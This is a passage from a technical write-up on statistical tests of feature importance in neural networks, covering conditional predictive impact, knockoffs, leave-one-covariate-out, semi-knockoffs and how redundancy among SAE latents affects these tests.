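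Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, found the same problem with lists of concepts. They simulated images using 100 concepts, 85 of which had no influence on the networks' representations. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance assigned to the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes, which consider one concept at a time. It grew by a factor of at most 1.2 with their own method, ICON, which considers all the listed concepts and the outcome together. They also edited a microscope lens into the test images for a skin-cancer classifier whose training images contained none. As they raised the lens's correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94, its share of the total importance reached 12% with the probe but stayed below 1% with ICON.

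ICON divides the variance of a layer's activations rather than the loss. It assigns variance that several concepts share to the strongest of them, whereas CPI assigns shared information to none of them. ICON also reports how much of the variance no listed concept explains, which helps show when the list may be too short.

### When the reduced set is too rich

Holding more features fixed guards against mistaking a bystander for a feature the network uses, but it also leaves less for the target feature to add. In the linear case the CPI is 2βwv, where v is the target feature's remaining variance once the reduced set is known. If the target feature has variance 1 and its best prediction from the reduced set has correlation ρ with it, the prediction accounts for a share ρ² of the variance, so v = 1 − ρ². With β = w = 1, the CPI is 2(1 − ρ²).

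The number of examples the test needs follows from the spread of the loss differences. Suppose the predictor is otherwise perfect, so that its only error with the true value h is a normal noise term ε with a variance of 1. Write D = h − h̃ for the gap between the true value and its replacement. Given the reduced set, h and h̃ are independent and each has a variance of v, so D has a variance of 2v. The loss difference is

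Δ = (D + ε)² − ε² = D² + 2Dε

and its mean is 2v. If D is normal, D² has a variance of 8v² and 2Dε has a variance of 8v. These two terms are uncorrelated, so the standard deviation of Δ is √(8v(1 + v)).

A one-sided 5% test rejects when the average loss difference is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. For an 80% chance of rejecting, the true mean has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher. Setting 2v equal to 2.486 standard errors and solving for the number of examples gives

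n ≈ 12.37 (1 + 1/v)

| Correlation ρ | Remaining variance v | CPI | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 78 |
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 0.04 | 634 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

The calculation treats the average as normally distributed, which is only a rough approximation with 25 examples. Watson and Wright simulated datasets with 300 examples and 1,000 features. CPI detected more true effects than the original knockoff filter when the features were uncorrelated, but fewer once the correlation between neighbouring features exceeded 0.5.

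Finding 634 examples is easy for a language model, so a correlation of 0.99 need not rule out a test. But the rest of a layer can determine a direction much more closely than that, even if no single unit is strongly correlated with it. If the activations are jointly normal with covariance matrix Σ, the remaining variance is

v = 1 / (uᵀΣ⁻¹u)

This is small whenever u overlaps with a combination of units that hardly varies. Such a combination is a weighted sum of h and the rest of the layer, so the rest of the layer nearly determines h.

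Neeraj and Sarkar (2026), in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, found a layer with many such combinations. The Particle Transformer classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from collider experiments. In its final normalisation layer, 17 principal components (uncorrelated directions, ordered by variance) capture 99.99% of the variance across 128 dimensions. Suppose, for illustration, that the 17 large components have equal variances and the other 111 share the remaining 0.01% equally. A direction with 99% of its squared length in the large components and 1% in the small ones then keeps only about 0.15% of its variance once the rest of the layer is known. Under the formula above, this requires about 8,000 examples. Other layers are less extreme. Just before this normalisation, it takes 106 components to capture the same share.

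It is debatable whether this redundancy should count against the direction. The test treats h as redundant because it could in principle be reconstructed from tiny variations elsewhere in the layer, but the network's later layers have fixed weights and may be unable to reconstruct it. A researcher could hold fixed only the large components of the rest of the layer, but a significant result would then no longer show that the direction adds anything beyond the rest of the layer.

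### Two identical coordinates

Now suppose that two coordinates of a layer are identical. Let a = b = s in every example, where s has a variance of 1, and let

Y = s + noise

f = 0.5a + 0.5b

so that the network reads half its signal from each coordinate. To test a, the researcher replaces it with a draw from its distribution given b. The only possible draw is b itself, so nothing changes, every loss difference is zero, and the CPI is zero. The same is true of b. To test the pair, the researcher draws a new value s̃ and puts it in both coordinates. The prediction changes from s to s̃, and the expected squared error rises by E[(s − s̃)²] = 2.

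The network uses both coordinates, since raising a by 1 while keeping b fixed would raise the output by 0.5. But no example in the data has such a mismatch, and CPI only uses replacements that could occur, so someone who tested the coordinates one at a time might conclude that the network uses neither. The CPI is also zero in the output design, so running both designs doesn't reveal the problem.

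Near-copies cause almost the same problem. If a and b have a correlation of ρ and the outcome is 0.5a + 0.5b + noise, each coordinate has a CPI of 0.5(1 − ρ²) and the pair has a CPI of 1 + ρ. At ρ = 0.9, the CPI is 0.095 for each coordinate and 1.9 for the pair.

Even if later layers read only a, with a weight of 1, and never read its copy b, a still has a CPI of zero given b. Including b in the reduced set therefore makes the test miss the only coordinate that affects the output. This redundancy is in the data before any intervention, unlike backup pathways, which take over after one.

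### Redundancy in SAE dictionaries

An SAE dictionary is usually overcomplete, meaning it has more latents than the layer has dimensions. Every latent is a fixed function of the same activations, so the other latents may nearly determine the target's value. For example, a top-k SAE keeps only the k largest latents for each token. If at least k latents had positive values before this selection, the target must be off when k others are active and on when only k − 1 are. Conditioning on all the other latents therefore fixes whether the target is active, and the replacement can change only how active it is.

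Researchers often add the SAE's reconstruction error back when they rerun the network, so that only the chosen latents change. If they also condition the replacement on this error, a latent usually has only one possible value. For example, suppose the encoder computes a latent's value z by adding 0.4 from everything else in the activations to 0.8z from the latent's own contribution. Then z = 0.4 + 0.8z, so z must be 2. Any latent with a standard ReLU encoder (one that sets negative values to zero) is fixed in the same way if the multiplier is below 1. Its CPI would be zero however much the network depended on it, so researchers should not condition the replacement on the error, even though they still add it back.

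Pairs of opposite latents are also partly redundant. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that latents active on a large share of tokens tend to form pairs that point in opposite directions. In an idealised pair, one latent carries the positive values of a quantity and the other the negative values. If the quantity has a standard normal distribution and β = w = 1, each latent has a CPI of 0.36 given the other, and the two together have a CPI of 2.

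A concept can also be spread over more than two latents. *Feature splitting* occurs when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) models splitting as several latents that share a direction and divide the original latent's inputs among them without overlap.

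Suppose ten latents split a concept in this way, with each covering a tenth of the concept's range. Suppose also that the concept is present in every example and that its values are spread evenly over the range. When the other nine latents are off, the target latent must be on, and its value can vary only within its own tenth, so its variance is a hundredth of the concept's. Each latent is on in a tenth of the examples, so its CPI is a thousandth of what the undivided concept's would be. The ten CPIs add up to 1% of the undivided concept's CPI, whereas testing the ten latents as a group recovers all of it.

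In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts with a continuous range of values, such as temperature, age and colour, which language models tend to represent along curves or surfaces. They found that real SAEs represent these concepts with a mix of latents, some of which respond to a narrow range of values while others overlap and are partly redundant. They call this pattern dilution, and argue that researchers should look for groups of latents instead of isolated directions.

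*Absorption* occurs when a general latent stays off for some inputs it should respond to because a more specific latent supplies the same information. In the main example from Chanin and colleagues, an SAE for Gemma-2-2B has a latent for tokens that start with S. It stays off for "short", where a latent for that word also supplies the information about the first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent, ablating that latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling. Training encourages absorption because the sparsity penalty is smaller when one latent is active instead of two.

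As an example of how absorption affects CPI, suppose that 10% of tokens start with S, that "short" makes up a fifth of these, and that the outcome and the network's output are both 1 for tokens starting with S and 0 for the rest. Without absorption, the general latent has a CPI of 0.147 given the "short" latent, and the "short" latent has a CPI of zero given the general one. With absorption, the "short" latent's CPI rises to 0.039. The general latent's CPI stays the same because the "short" latent reveals the first letter of "short" tokens in both cases. Absorption therefore leaves the letter feature detectable here, but gives part of the credit for it to a latent whose label has nothing to do with spelling. Tested as a pair, the two latents have a CPI of 0.18 with or without absorption.

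### How common splitting and absorption are

Most measurements use the first-letter task that Chanin and colleagues introduced. A letter counts as split if letting a small probe use one more latent raises its F1 score by more than 0.03. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses this threshold. A case counts as absorption when the letter's own latents are all off, a linear probe on the activations still detects the letter, and one other latent slightly aligned with that probe has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens the linear probe classifies correctly.

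*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that the highest average absorption rates were about 0.35 and that rates increased with the size and sparsity of the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues think their measure underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakly active. According to the review, the measure also depends on three hand-set thresholds and has no estimated false-positive rate.

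*C²R* (2026) measured an absorption rate of 0.20 for a standard SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The same SAE averaged 1.12 latents per letter, or 29 latents for 26 letters. A new training penalty reduced these figures to 0.06 and 1.08. In SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark covered in the review, increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents worsened absorption for every type of SAE except Matryoshka SAEs, which build a hierarchy into the dictionary.

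*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found no evidence of absorption in SAEs trained on MLP outputs, though this may be because the measure was designed for SAEs trained elsewhere in the network. Splitting can also be much worse than the spelling results suggest. The review describes work by Makelov and colleagues (2025), who found that a single yes-or-no attribute in GPT-2 small, the position of a name in a sentence, was spread over at least ten latents.

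None of these figures measures how much of a latent's variance remains once the reduced set is known, which determines its CPI. A researcher can estimate this by training a model to predict the target feature from the reduced set and checking its error on new examples. Reporting the estimate alongside the CPI would help readers tell a redundant feature from an irrelevant one.

### Testing groups, and what it costs

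Watson and Wright define CPI for "one or several features", so the test needs no modification for groups. The researcher replaces all the members at once, drawing their new values jointly given the features outside the group. In the linear case, the CPI of a group is

CPI = 2βᵀVw

where β and w are now lists of weights and V is the covariance matrix of the members given the reduced set. Redundancy within the group no longer matters, but redundancy between the group and the reduced set still does.

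When pairs of informative units in the DNA simulations had a correlation of 0.9, conditional tests of single units needed at least 2,000 sequences to detect them reliably, or 4,000 when the tests used relevance scores. Testing clusters from the top of a hierarchy down found almost every pair even with 200 sequences.

Neeraj and Sarkar got a similar result with the Particle Transformer. They tested whether each SAE latent affected the output, matched a known physical quantity and reappeared when they retrained the SAE. No single latent met all three criteria after correction for multiple testing. They then ablated groups of latents that matched a given quantity and compared the damage with that from ablating random groups of equal energy. In every dictionary and training run, this gave evidence that the network relies on jet mass. The difference between the single-latent and group results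 can't be attributed to redundancy alone, because the criteria for single latents were stricter and those latents often failed to reappear after retraining.

A significant group result shows only that at least one member matters, not which one or how many. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) ablated selected sets of latents in 12 combinations of task and SAE type, and accuracy fell every time, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. The paper notes that this doesn't mean each latent in a set is individually necessary.

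Groups can also contain members that contribute nothing or make predictions worse. In the toy network from the previous section, h₁ has a CPI of 2 in the frozen-network design, and so does the group of h₁ and h₂, although the network doesn't use h₂. The group of h₁ and h₄ has a CPI of 1, because the harm from h₄ cancels half the benefit of h₁. If a group's harm equaled its benefit, its CPI would be zero.

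A rejection is less informative for a larger group, and a group that contains the whole layer only tests whether the layer helps at all. It therefore makes sense to group features likely to be redundant, such as latents that are strongly correlated or respond to neighbouring values of one concept, and to choose the groups using separate data. If a group has a large CPI but each of its members has a CPI near zero, the test cannot identify which members the network relies on. To find out, a researcher would have to change some members without the others, which means running the network on combinations of activations that rarely or never occur in the data.

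## Removing the feature by refitting or by replacing its values

Refitting a predictor without the target feature avoids unrealistic combinations of feature values, because the removed feature needs no replacement value. Replacing the feature's values leaves the predictor unchanged, but the result depends on how realistic the replacements are.

### Leaving the feature out

*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016) proposed leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO). A researcher splits the data in half and fits two predictors of the same kind on the first half, one with the target feature and one without it. For each example in the second half, the loss difference is the error of the predictor without the feature minus the error of the predictor with it. If the mean or median difference is above zero, removing the feature made predictions worse.

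In one simulation, Lei and colleagues used 200 observations of 500 features, only five of which affected the outcome. The lasso, a linear regression that sets most weights to zero, kept 17 features, including all five relevant ones. They then refitted it 17 times, leaving out one of these features each time. The confidence intervals for the median loss difference were well above zero for the five relevant features and close to zero for the other 12.

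In the linear case, Y = βh + a(R) + noise, the best predictor with the target feature is βh + a(R). The best predictor without it has to use the average of h given the reduced set, E[h | R]. The two predictions differ by β(h − E[h | R]), so under squared error

LOCO = β²v

where v is again the variance of h given R. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, give the same formula.

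This is half the CPI of a well-fitted probe, 2β²v. The refitted predictor in effect fills in the average value of h given R, and the error of that average has variance v. A random draw also varies around the average with variance v, so its error has variance 2v. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026) show in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* that if a researcher averages the predictions over K conditional draws before computing the squared error, the loss difference approaches (1 + 1/K) times the LOCO value. One draw gives twice the LOCO value and 50 draws give 1.02 times. This corrects an earlier theorem by Hooker and colleagues that dropping a feature and conditionally replacing it have the same effect.

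Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) show in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that if both predictors are the best possible, a nonzero LOCO value under squared error or cross-entropy means that the feature and the outcome are conditionally dependent. Under cross-entropy, a value of zero also means that they are conditionally independent. Real predictors fall short of this, and because LOCO compares two separately fitted models, their errors may not cancel. For an irrelevant feature in a linear model with normally distributed features, Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that LOCO's bias shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, while the bias of conditional replacement shrinks like 1/n².

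LOCO also needs a new model for every feature. Testing all the latents in Enkhbayar's dictionary would take 32,768 refits, and the computing time for this kind of refitting is one reason Watson and Wright turned to knockoffs. But refitting a linear probe for a few directions takes little time. LOCO is then a sensible choice for the fitted-probe design because it doesn't require a model of how the activations are distributed.

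### Why refitting cannot test a frozen network

The formula β²v doesn't contain w, the weight that the network gives the feature. In the toy network with four independent features, LOCO gives h₁, h₂ and h₄ a value of 1 and h₃ a value of 0. Scrambling all the network's weights after the layer that contains these features wouldn't change these values. LOCO therefore can't distinguish h₁, which the network uses correctly, from h₂, which it ignores, or h₄, which it uses with the wrong sign.

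Comparing the frozen network with a new model fitted without the feature is worse. With a noise variance of 1, the toy network's mean squared error is 4.5, mostly because it ignores h₂ and misuses h₄. A new linear model that lacks h₁ but uses the other features properly has an error of 2. Subtracting the network's error from the new model's gives −2.5, so h₁ would look harmful even though it is the one feature the network uses well.

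Retraining the network itself with the feature blocked would change its other weights. Earlier layers might learn to represent sentiment in another direction, leaving nothing in the new network that corresponds to the target feature. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) raises the same concern about LOCO in general, noting that retraining produces "an entirely different model". To learn about a particular network, a researcher has to keep its weights and change the activations.

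### What to put in the feature's place

The simplest replacement is zero, which Guo and colleagues used for SAE latents. Another replacement is the feature's mean over many examples. Shuffling gives each example the feature's value from a random other example, so the values are real but no longer match the reduced set. A conditional draw is a random value from the feature's distribution given the reduced set, and the conditional mean is the average of that distribution.

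An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that the outcome depends only on x_R, and that x_S and x_R have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. They are jointly normal, so x_S equals 0.9·x_R plus an independent part with a variance of 0.19. The network makes the correct prediction from x_R but then adds

0.5 · (x_S − 0.9·x_R)

This extra term is pure error, with a mean square of 0.25 × 0.19 = 0.0475. All the replacements above have the form c·x_R plus independent noise with variance q. After the replacement, the mean square of the extra term is 0.25 × ((c − 0.9)² + q), so the expected loss difference is

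E[Δ] = 0.25 × ((c − 0.9)² + q − 0.19)

| Replacement for x_S | c | q | Expected loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional draw | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Conditional mean | 0.9 | 0 | −0.0475 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0.155 |
| Shuffled value | 0 | 1 | 0.405 |

The conditional draw gives the right answer, since x_S adds no information about the outcome once x_R is known. Mean replacement and shuffling both wrongly indicate that it does. With normally distributed outcome noise of variance 1 and 1,000 examples, their t-statistics would be about 4.7 and 8.2. Replacing x_S with zero gives the same result as replacing it with the mean here only because the mean is zero. If x_S had a mean of 3 and the network subtracted that mean, replacing x_S with zero would raise the loss by 2.405.

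These false alarms occur because the network computes the gap between x_S and 0.9·x_R. This gap has a standard deviation of 0.44 in real data, but shuffling raises it to 1.35 by creating pairs of values that would rarely or never occur otherwise. The network does use x_S, since the conditional draw gives a CPI of 0.095 in the output design. It would therefore be correct to conclude from shuffling that the network uses x_S, but wrong to conclude that x_S helps it predict the outcome.

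Replacing x_S with its conditional mean gives a negative value because it removes the useless variation that x_S adds to the output. This result is informative for linear predictors, and equals LOCO when w = β, but it can mislead for nonlinear predictors. Suppose a feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the values of the features in the reduced set, and the network uses only its square. The square is always 1, so the feature never affects the output on real data, but replacing it with its average of 0 changes the output every time.

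Replacing an SAE latent's value with its mean causes a similar problem. If a latent is active on 1% of tokens, its mean is a small positive value that may never occur, yet every token receives it. Zero is at least a common value for such a latent, but it is also unrealistic where the other features make it almost certain that the latent is active.

### When shuffling might be preferable

In the linear case with a frozen network f = wh + b(R), shuffling gives an expected loss difference of

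2w × (β·Var(h) + Cov(h, a(R) − b(R)))

The first term doesn't shrink when the reduced set nearly determines h, whereas CPI does. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) likewise concludes that correlation between features reduces LOCO but doesn't affect shuffling-based importance. The second term comes from the network's mistakes with the other features, a(R) − b(R), and doesn't depend on what h adds. In the example above, β is zero, so all of the 0.405 comes from this term.

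Insensitivity to correlation can be an advantage. When two coordinates are identical and the network reads half its signal from each, CPI is zero for both, but shuffling one of them raises the squared error by 0.5. Verdinelli and Wasserman wanted a measure that is insensitive to correlation, so they defined a decorrelated version of LOCO, the value LOCO would have if the target feature were independent of the others and the outcome still depended on all of them in the same way. In the linear case this is β²·Var(h).

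This quantity is hard to estimate when features are highly correlated. Many combinations of their values never appear in the data, so any estimate of the outcome for those combinations is extrapolation. Verdinelli and Wasserman found that confidence intervals were wide unless they assumed a simple form for the relationship between the features and the outcome. In a frozen network, a researcher can compute the output for any combination of activations, but if the combination never occurs, there is no true outcome to compare the output with.

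### What makes a copy a knockoff

Watson and Wright use knockoffs, which *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) defines by two properties. Let X = (X₁, …, X_p) be the features and X̃ = (X̃₁, …, X̃_p) their knockoffs.

- *Swap exchangeability:* for any subset of the features, exchanging each of its members with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all 2p variables unchanged.
- *Independence of the outcome:* X̃ ⊥ Y | X, so the copies carry no information about the outcome beyond what the real features carry. This holds automatically if the researcher makes the copies without looking at Y.

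With three features, for example, the list (X₁, X₂, X₃, X̃₁, X̃₂, X̃₃) must have the same distribution as (X₁, X̃₂, X̃₃, X̃₁, X₂, X₃). Each knockoff therefore has the same correlation with every other feature as the original does. It also follows that if a feature is conditionally independent of the outcome, swapping it with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of the features and the outcome unchanged, so its CPI is zero.

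For jointly normal features with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, Candès and colleagues give an explicit construction. The researcher first chooses a number s_j ≥ 0 for each feature, which sets the covariance between the feature and its knockoff to Var(X_j) − s_j. The matrix 2Σ − diag(s) must have no negative eigenvalues, where diag(s) is the matrix with the numbers s_j on its diagonal. For each example, written as a row X, the researcher then draws the whole row of knockoffs from a normal distribution with

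mean = X − XΣ⁻¹diag(s)

covariance = 2diag(s) − diag(s)Σ⁻¹diag(s)

Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. A common choice is to give every feature the same s, the smaller of 1 and twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. The smallest eigenvalue here is 0.1, so s = 0.2 and each feature has a correlation of 0.8 with its knockoff. Given X₁ and X₂, the knockoff of X₁ has a mean of −0.05·X₁ + 0.95·X₂ and a variance of about 0.19. If X₁ is 2 and X₂ is 1.5, the knockoff of X₁ is usually within 0.44 of 1.32.

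In the linear case, a feature's CPI with such a knockoff is 2βws_j. This equals the earlier value, 2βwv, when s_j = v, and is zero when the knockoff is an exact copy of the original. An exact copy satisfies both parts of the definition, so a valid knockoff can give a CPI of zero even when the model uses the feature.

Giving every feature the same s makes this a practical problem in wide layers. Suppose two of a layer's 128 units have a correlation of 0.999 with each other, and the other 126 are uncorrelated with every other unit. The smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 0.001, so s is 0.002 for every unit, and the CPI of an uncorrelated unit falls from 2βw to 0.004βw. Candès and colleagues also describe an optimisation that chooses each s_j separately, but it is too slow for large numbers of features, so they approximate it by splitting the features into blocks. Even with an approximation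 like this, Watson and Wright needed about 49 hours to generate knockoffs for their gene data.

Testing one feature at a time requires much less than the original knockoff filter, which handles all the features at once and so needs replacements that can be swapped in for any subset of them. For a single feature, the replacement must have the same joint distribution with the reduced set as the real feature has, and the researcher must not use the outcome to make the replacement. A conditional draw satisfies both requirements.

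### Replacing one probe direction

As before, the value along a probe direction u is h = u·x. The rest of the layer is r = x − hu. If the activations are roughly normal, a researcher can draw a replacement for h as follows.

1. Record activations on a separate set of examples and estimate their mean m and covariance Σ.
2. Compute the remaining variance, v = 1/(uᵀΣ⁻¹u).
3. For each test example, compute the expected value of h given the rest of the layer, h* = v·uᵀΣ⁻¹(m − r).
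4. Draw h̃ = h* + √v·z, where z is a fresh standard normal number.
5. Give the later layers x̃ = x + (h̃ − h)u instead of x, and compute the loss.

If there are two units with a correlation of 0.9 and u points along the first, this gives h* = 0.9·r₂ and v = 0.19, as in the example above. For a group of directions, the researcher follows the same steps with a matrix in place of u and draws all the new values jointly.

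In a language model, later layers also use the activations of other tokens, and neighbouring tokens often have similar sentiment. If the researcher draws h̃ using only the rest of the layer at the same token, it may not fit the surrounding tokens, and the test could produce the same kind of false alarm as shuffling. The reduced set should therefore include the surrounding activations, either in full or in a condensed form such as their average along u.

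### Why activations are hard to imitate

Many activations are far from normally distributed. For example, a unit might be zero on 90% of tokens and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 on the rest. A normal distribution with the same overall mean and variance produces negative values 41% of the time, although the real unit is never negative. Setting those values to zero still leaves the unit active on 59% of tokens instead of 10%. The real unit also exceeds 3 on about one token in 200, while a draw from the normal distribution does so less than once in ten billion.

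This mismatch matters because the later layers of real networks are nonlinear, so a value that never occurs in the data can have a large effect. It wouldn't matter for a linear network under squared error, where the expected loss depends only on the conditional mean and variance of the replacement. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Metropolized Knockoff Sampling*, stress that matching means and covariances is generally not enough when the data aren't normally distributed.

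Small errors in the replacement matter more when features are nearly collinear. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, if the researcher estimates the coefficient c as 0.8 instead of 0.9 but gets the variance right, the expected loss difference for the uninformative feature is 0.0025 instead of zero. This difference is tiny, but it would have an 80% chance of being statistically significant in a test with about 400,000 independent examples. More data makes such a false positive more likely, unless the researcher also uses the data to improve the replacement.

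Bates and colleagues proved that no method can generate knockoffs efficiently for every distribution if it can only look up the features' probability density at individual points, up to a constant factor. Such a method, if it is exact for every density, needs at least 2ᵏ − 1 lookups to produce knockoffs that differ from the originals in k features. For all 128 units of a layer, that is at least about 3 × 10³⁸ lookups.

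Efficient methods exist for distributions with a known, simple structure, such as a chain in which each feature depends directly only on its neighbours, but a network's layer is not guaranteed to have such a structure. For a single feature, the bound is just one lookup, so it doesn't prevent testing one direction at a time. That test is still difficult because nobody knows the density of the activations.

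If a researcher has a good model of that density, Bates and colleagues' method can correct a crude replacement. It proposes a new value, for instance from a normal distribution, and compares how probable the activations are with the new value and with the old one. It then accepts the proposal with a probability based on that comparison. After a rejection, the feature keeps its original value and the loss difference is zero, so bad proposals weaken the test but don't make it invalid.

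Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider normalising flows, a flexible kind of neural density model, theoretically sound but impractical because they need so many training samples. This objection is weaker for a language model than for a genetic study of 94 tumours, because interpretability researchers can record activations on as much unlabelled text as they like.

A latent that is usually off combines a yes-or-no variable, whether it is on, with a continuous one, its strength when on. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* extends Watson and Wright's test to tables that mix categories and numbers. It builds knockoffs one feature at a time, using a model suited to each feature's type. A researcher could do something similar for a single latent by using a logistic regression on the reduced set to draw whether the latent is on, and then drawing its strength if it is.

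### Checking the replacements

Watson and Wright warn that the test does not generally control false alarms when knockoffs are poor. For a paired test of the losses, Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that the false alarm rate exceeds its intended level by at most the total variation distance between the distribution the researcher samples from and the true one. This distance is the largest possible difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. It covers the whole set of replacements, so small errors on each example can add up. The distance is hard to measure because nobody knows the true distribution, but several checks can reveal a bad replacement.

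The easiest check is to compare the real and replaced values directly, including the share of zeros and the largest values. This would catch normally distributed replacements for a sparse unit but not shuffling, which preserves the feature's distribution. To catch shuffling, a researcher can train a classifier to tell real activations (h, R) from altered ones (h̃, R) and test it on new examples. Accuracy clearly above 50% means the replacement doesn't fit the reduced set. Accuracy near 50% is reassuring only if the classifier can find the differences the network would respond to.

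A control with artificial labels tests the whole procedure. The researcher fits a model that predicts the outcome from the reduced set alone, draws labels from this model, and repeats the test with these labels and the same network. By construction, the target feature adds no information about the artificial labels, so an average loss difference clearly different from zero must come from the replacement. In the example with x_S and x_R, both shuffling and mean replacement would fail this control.

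None of these checks detects a replacement that is too similar to the original. An exact copy passes all of them, so researchers should also report how strongly h̃ correlates with h conditional on the reduced set.

### The other CPI

Like *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Reyero Lobo and colleagues use "CPI" for conditional permutation importance, the method from *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*. It computes the same average loss difference as Watson and Wright's conditional predictive impact but makes the replacement differently. A regression predicts the target feature from the reduced set, and the researcher adds the prediction error from another, randomly chosen example:

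h̃ = ν̂(R) + shuffled residual

where ν̂(R) is the regression's prediction and a residual is the true value minus the prediction. Halving the result, as *Disentangled Feature Importance* does, makes it match LOCO, but it also means that two studies can report "CPI" values that differ by a factor of two for the same feature and predictor.

Shuffling the residuals gives valid conditional draws if the regression is accurate and the size of its errors doesn't depend on the reduced set. Jointly normal features meet the second condition, but sparse latents usually don't. Suppose a latent is 2 on half of all tokens about films and 0 on all other tokens. The regression predicts 1 for film tokens and 0 for the rest, so the residuals are 1 or −1 for film tokens and 0 elsewhere. After shuffling, some film tokens get 1 and some non-film tokens get −1, values the latent never takes. Shuffling residuals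 only among similar tokens would avoid this.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the method tolerates more error than this suggests, a property they call double robustness. In large samples, an uninformative feature gets an importance of zero if either the replacement is accurate or the predictor has learned not to use the feature. They also tested this by adding an artificial feature, a noisy function of the real ones, to breast cancer data. The method gave it no importance, even when it was strongly correlated with the real features.

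Double robustness protects less against false positives when the network is frozen. A probe trained on the outcome learns to ignore uninformative features, but a frozen network can still use one, as with the x_S term above or h₃ in the toy network. The test then avoids a false positive only if the replacement values are accurate.

### Semi-knockoffs

Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, reduce this dependence on the replacement by never comparing it with the real value. Their method draws two replacements for each example, one based on the reduced set alone and one based on the reduced set and the outcome:

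h̃₁ drawn given R

h̃₂ drawn given R and Y

The loss difference is the loss with h̃₁ minus the loss with h̃₂. If the target feature h is conditionally independent of the outcome Y, knowing Y doesn't help to predict h, so both replacements have the same distribution and the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. If h is informative, h̃₂ carries some of its information about Y, and a predictor that uses this information well has a lower loss with h̃₂. With perfect draws, h̃₂ has the same relationship to the reduced set and the outcome as the real feature does, so for a frozen network the expected difference equals Watson and Wright's CPI.

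In practice the method fits two regressions for h, one with Y as an input and one without, and adds shuffled residuals to the predictions of each. Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that the resulting replacements are not valid knockoffs. They don't need to be, because any flaw that affects both replacements equally tends to cancel.

The method also doesn't require test examples that the predictor has never seen. That saves data when fitting a probe, and it could matter more for language models whose developers don't disclose their training text, since a researcher may not know whether the model was trained on a test sentence.

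The error guarantee is exact only if the researcher knows the true averages of h given R, and given R and Y. For estimated averages, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the two distributions of losses converge for an uninformative feature under certain conditions, and they conjecture that error control carries over. They tried the method in a simulation with 300 examples, 50 features and a neural network as the predictor. The only relevant feature had a correlation of about 0.89 with an irrelevant one. With five random shuffles per example, Semi-knockoffs had the most power of the methods they compared.

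These experiments concern a predictor's inputs, where simple regressions often work well. In a network's layer, h may depend on the reduced set in a complicated way that the regression without Y misses. Since Y also depends on the reduced set, it can then help predict h even when h is uninformative. The second replacement would fit the reduced set better than the first, and the test could still give a false positive.

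## From loss differences to a p-value with a known error rate

Once a researcher has chosen the outcome, the predictor, the reduced set and the replacement, CPI produces one loss difference for each test example. The average of these differences is rarely exactly zero, even for a useless feature, so the researcher needs to know how large it could be by chance alone.

### The algorithm

Watson and Wright's algorithm has five steps.

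1. Train the predictor f. A frozen network needs no training, so the researcher skips this step.
2. Generate replacement values for the target feature without looking at the outcome.
3. For each test example, compute the loss twice, once with the replacement value and once with the original.
4. Subtract the original loss from the replaced one to get Δ_i, and average the Δ_i to estimate the CPI.
5. Apply a statistical test to the Δ_i to get a p-value and a confidence interval.

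The last step can use any test for paired measurements. Watson and Wright use a t-test for large samples and Fisher's exact test for small ones. Wright's R package also offers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a binomial test and a Bayesian test.

### The paired t-test

The t-test compares the average loss difference with its standard error, SE = s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n differences:

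t = (average of Δ_i) / SE

The p-value is the probability of getting a value at least as large as the observed t statistic from a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution describes the statistic when the feature's CPI is exactly zero. The null hypothesis also allows a negative CPI, which makes a large t even less likely.

Suppose a researcher tests a sentiment direction on 400 independent examples. The average loss difference is 0.012 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the standard error is 0.10/√400 = 0.005 and t is 2.4. The test is one-sided, so the p-value is about 0.008, and the 95% confidence interval starts at 0.012 − 1.65 × 0.005, or about 0.004, and has no upper limit.

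Pairing makes such small effects detectable. Without pairing, we would compare the average loss on 400 original examples with the average loss on 400 different examples that have the feature replaced. If the losses have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between those averages would have a standard error of 0.071, and the same effect would give a t of only 0.17.

### Tokens from the same document

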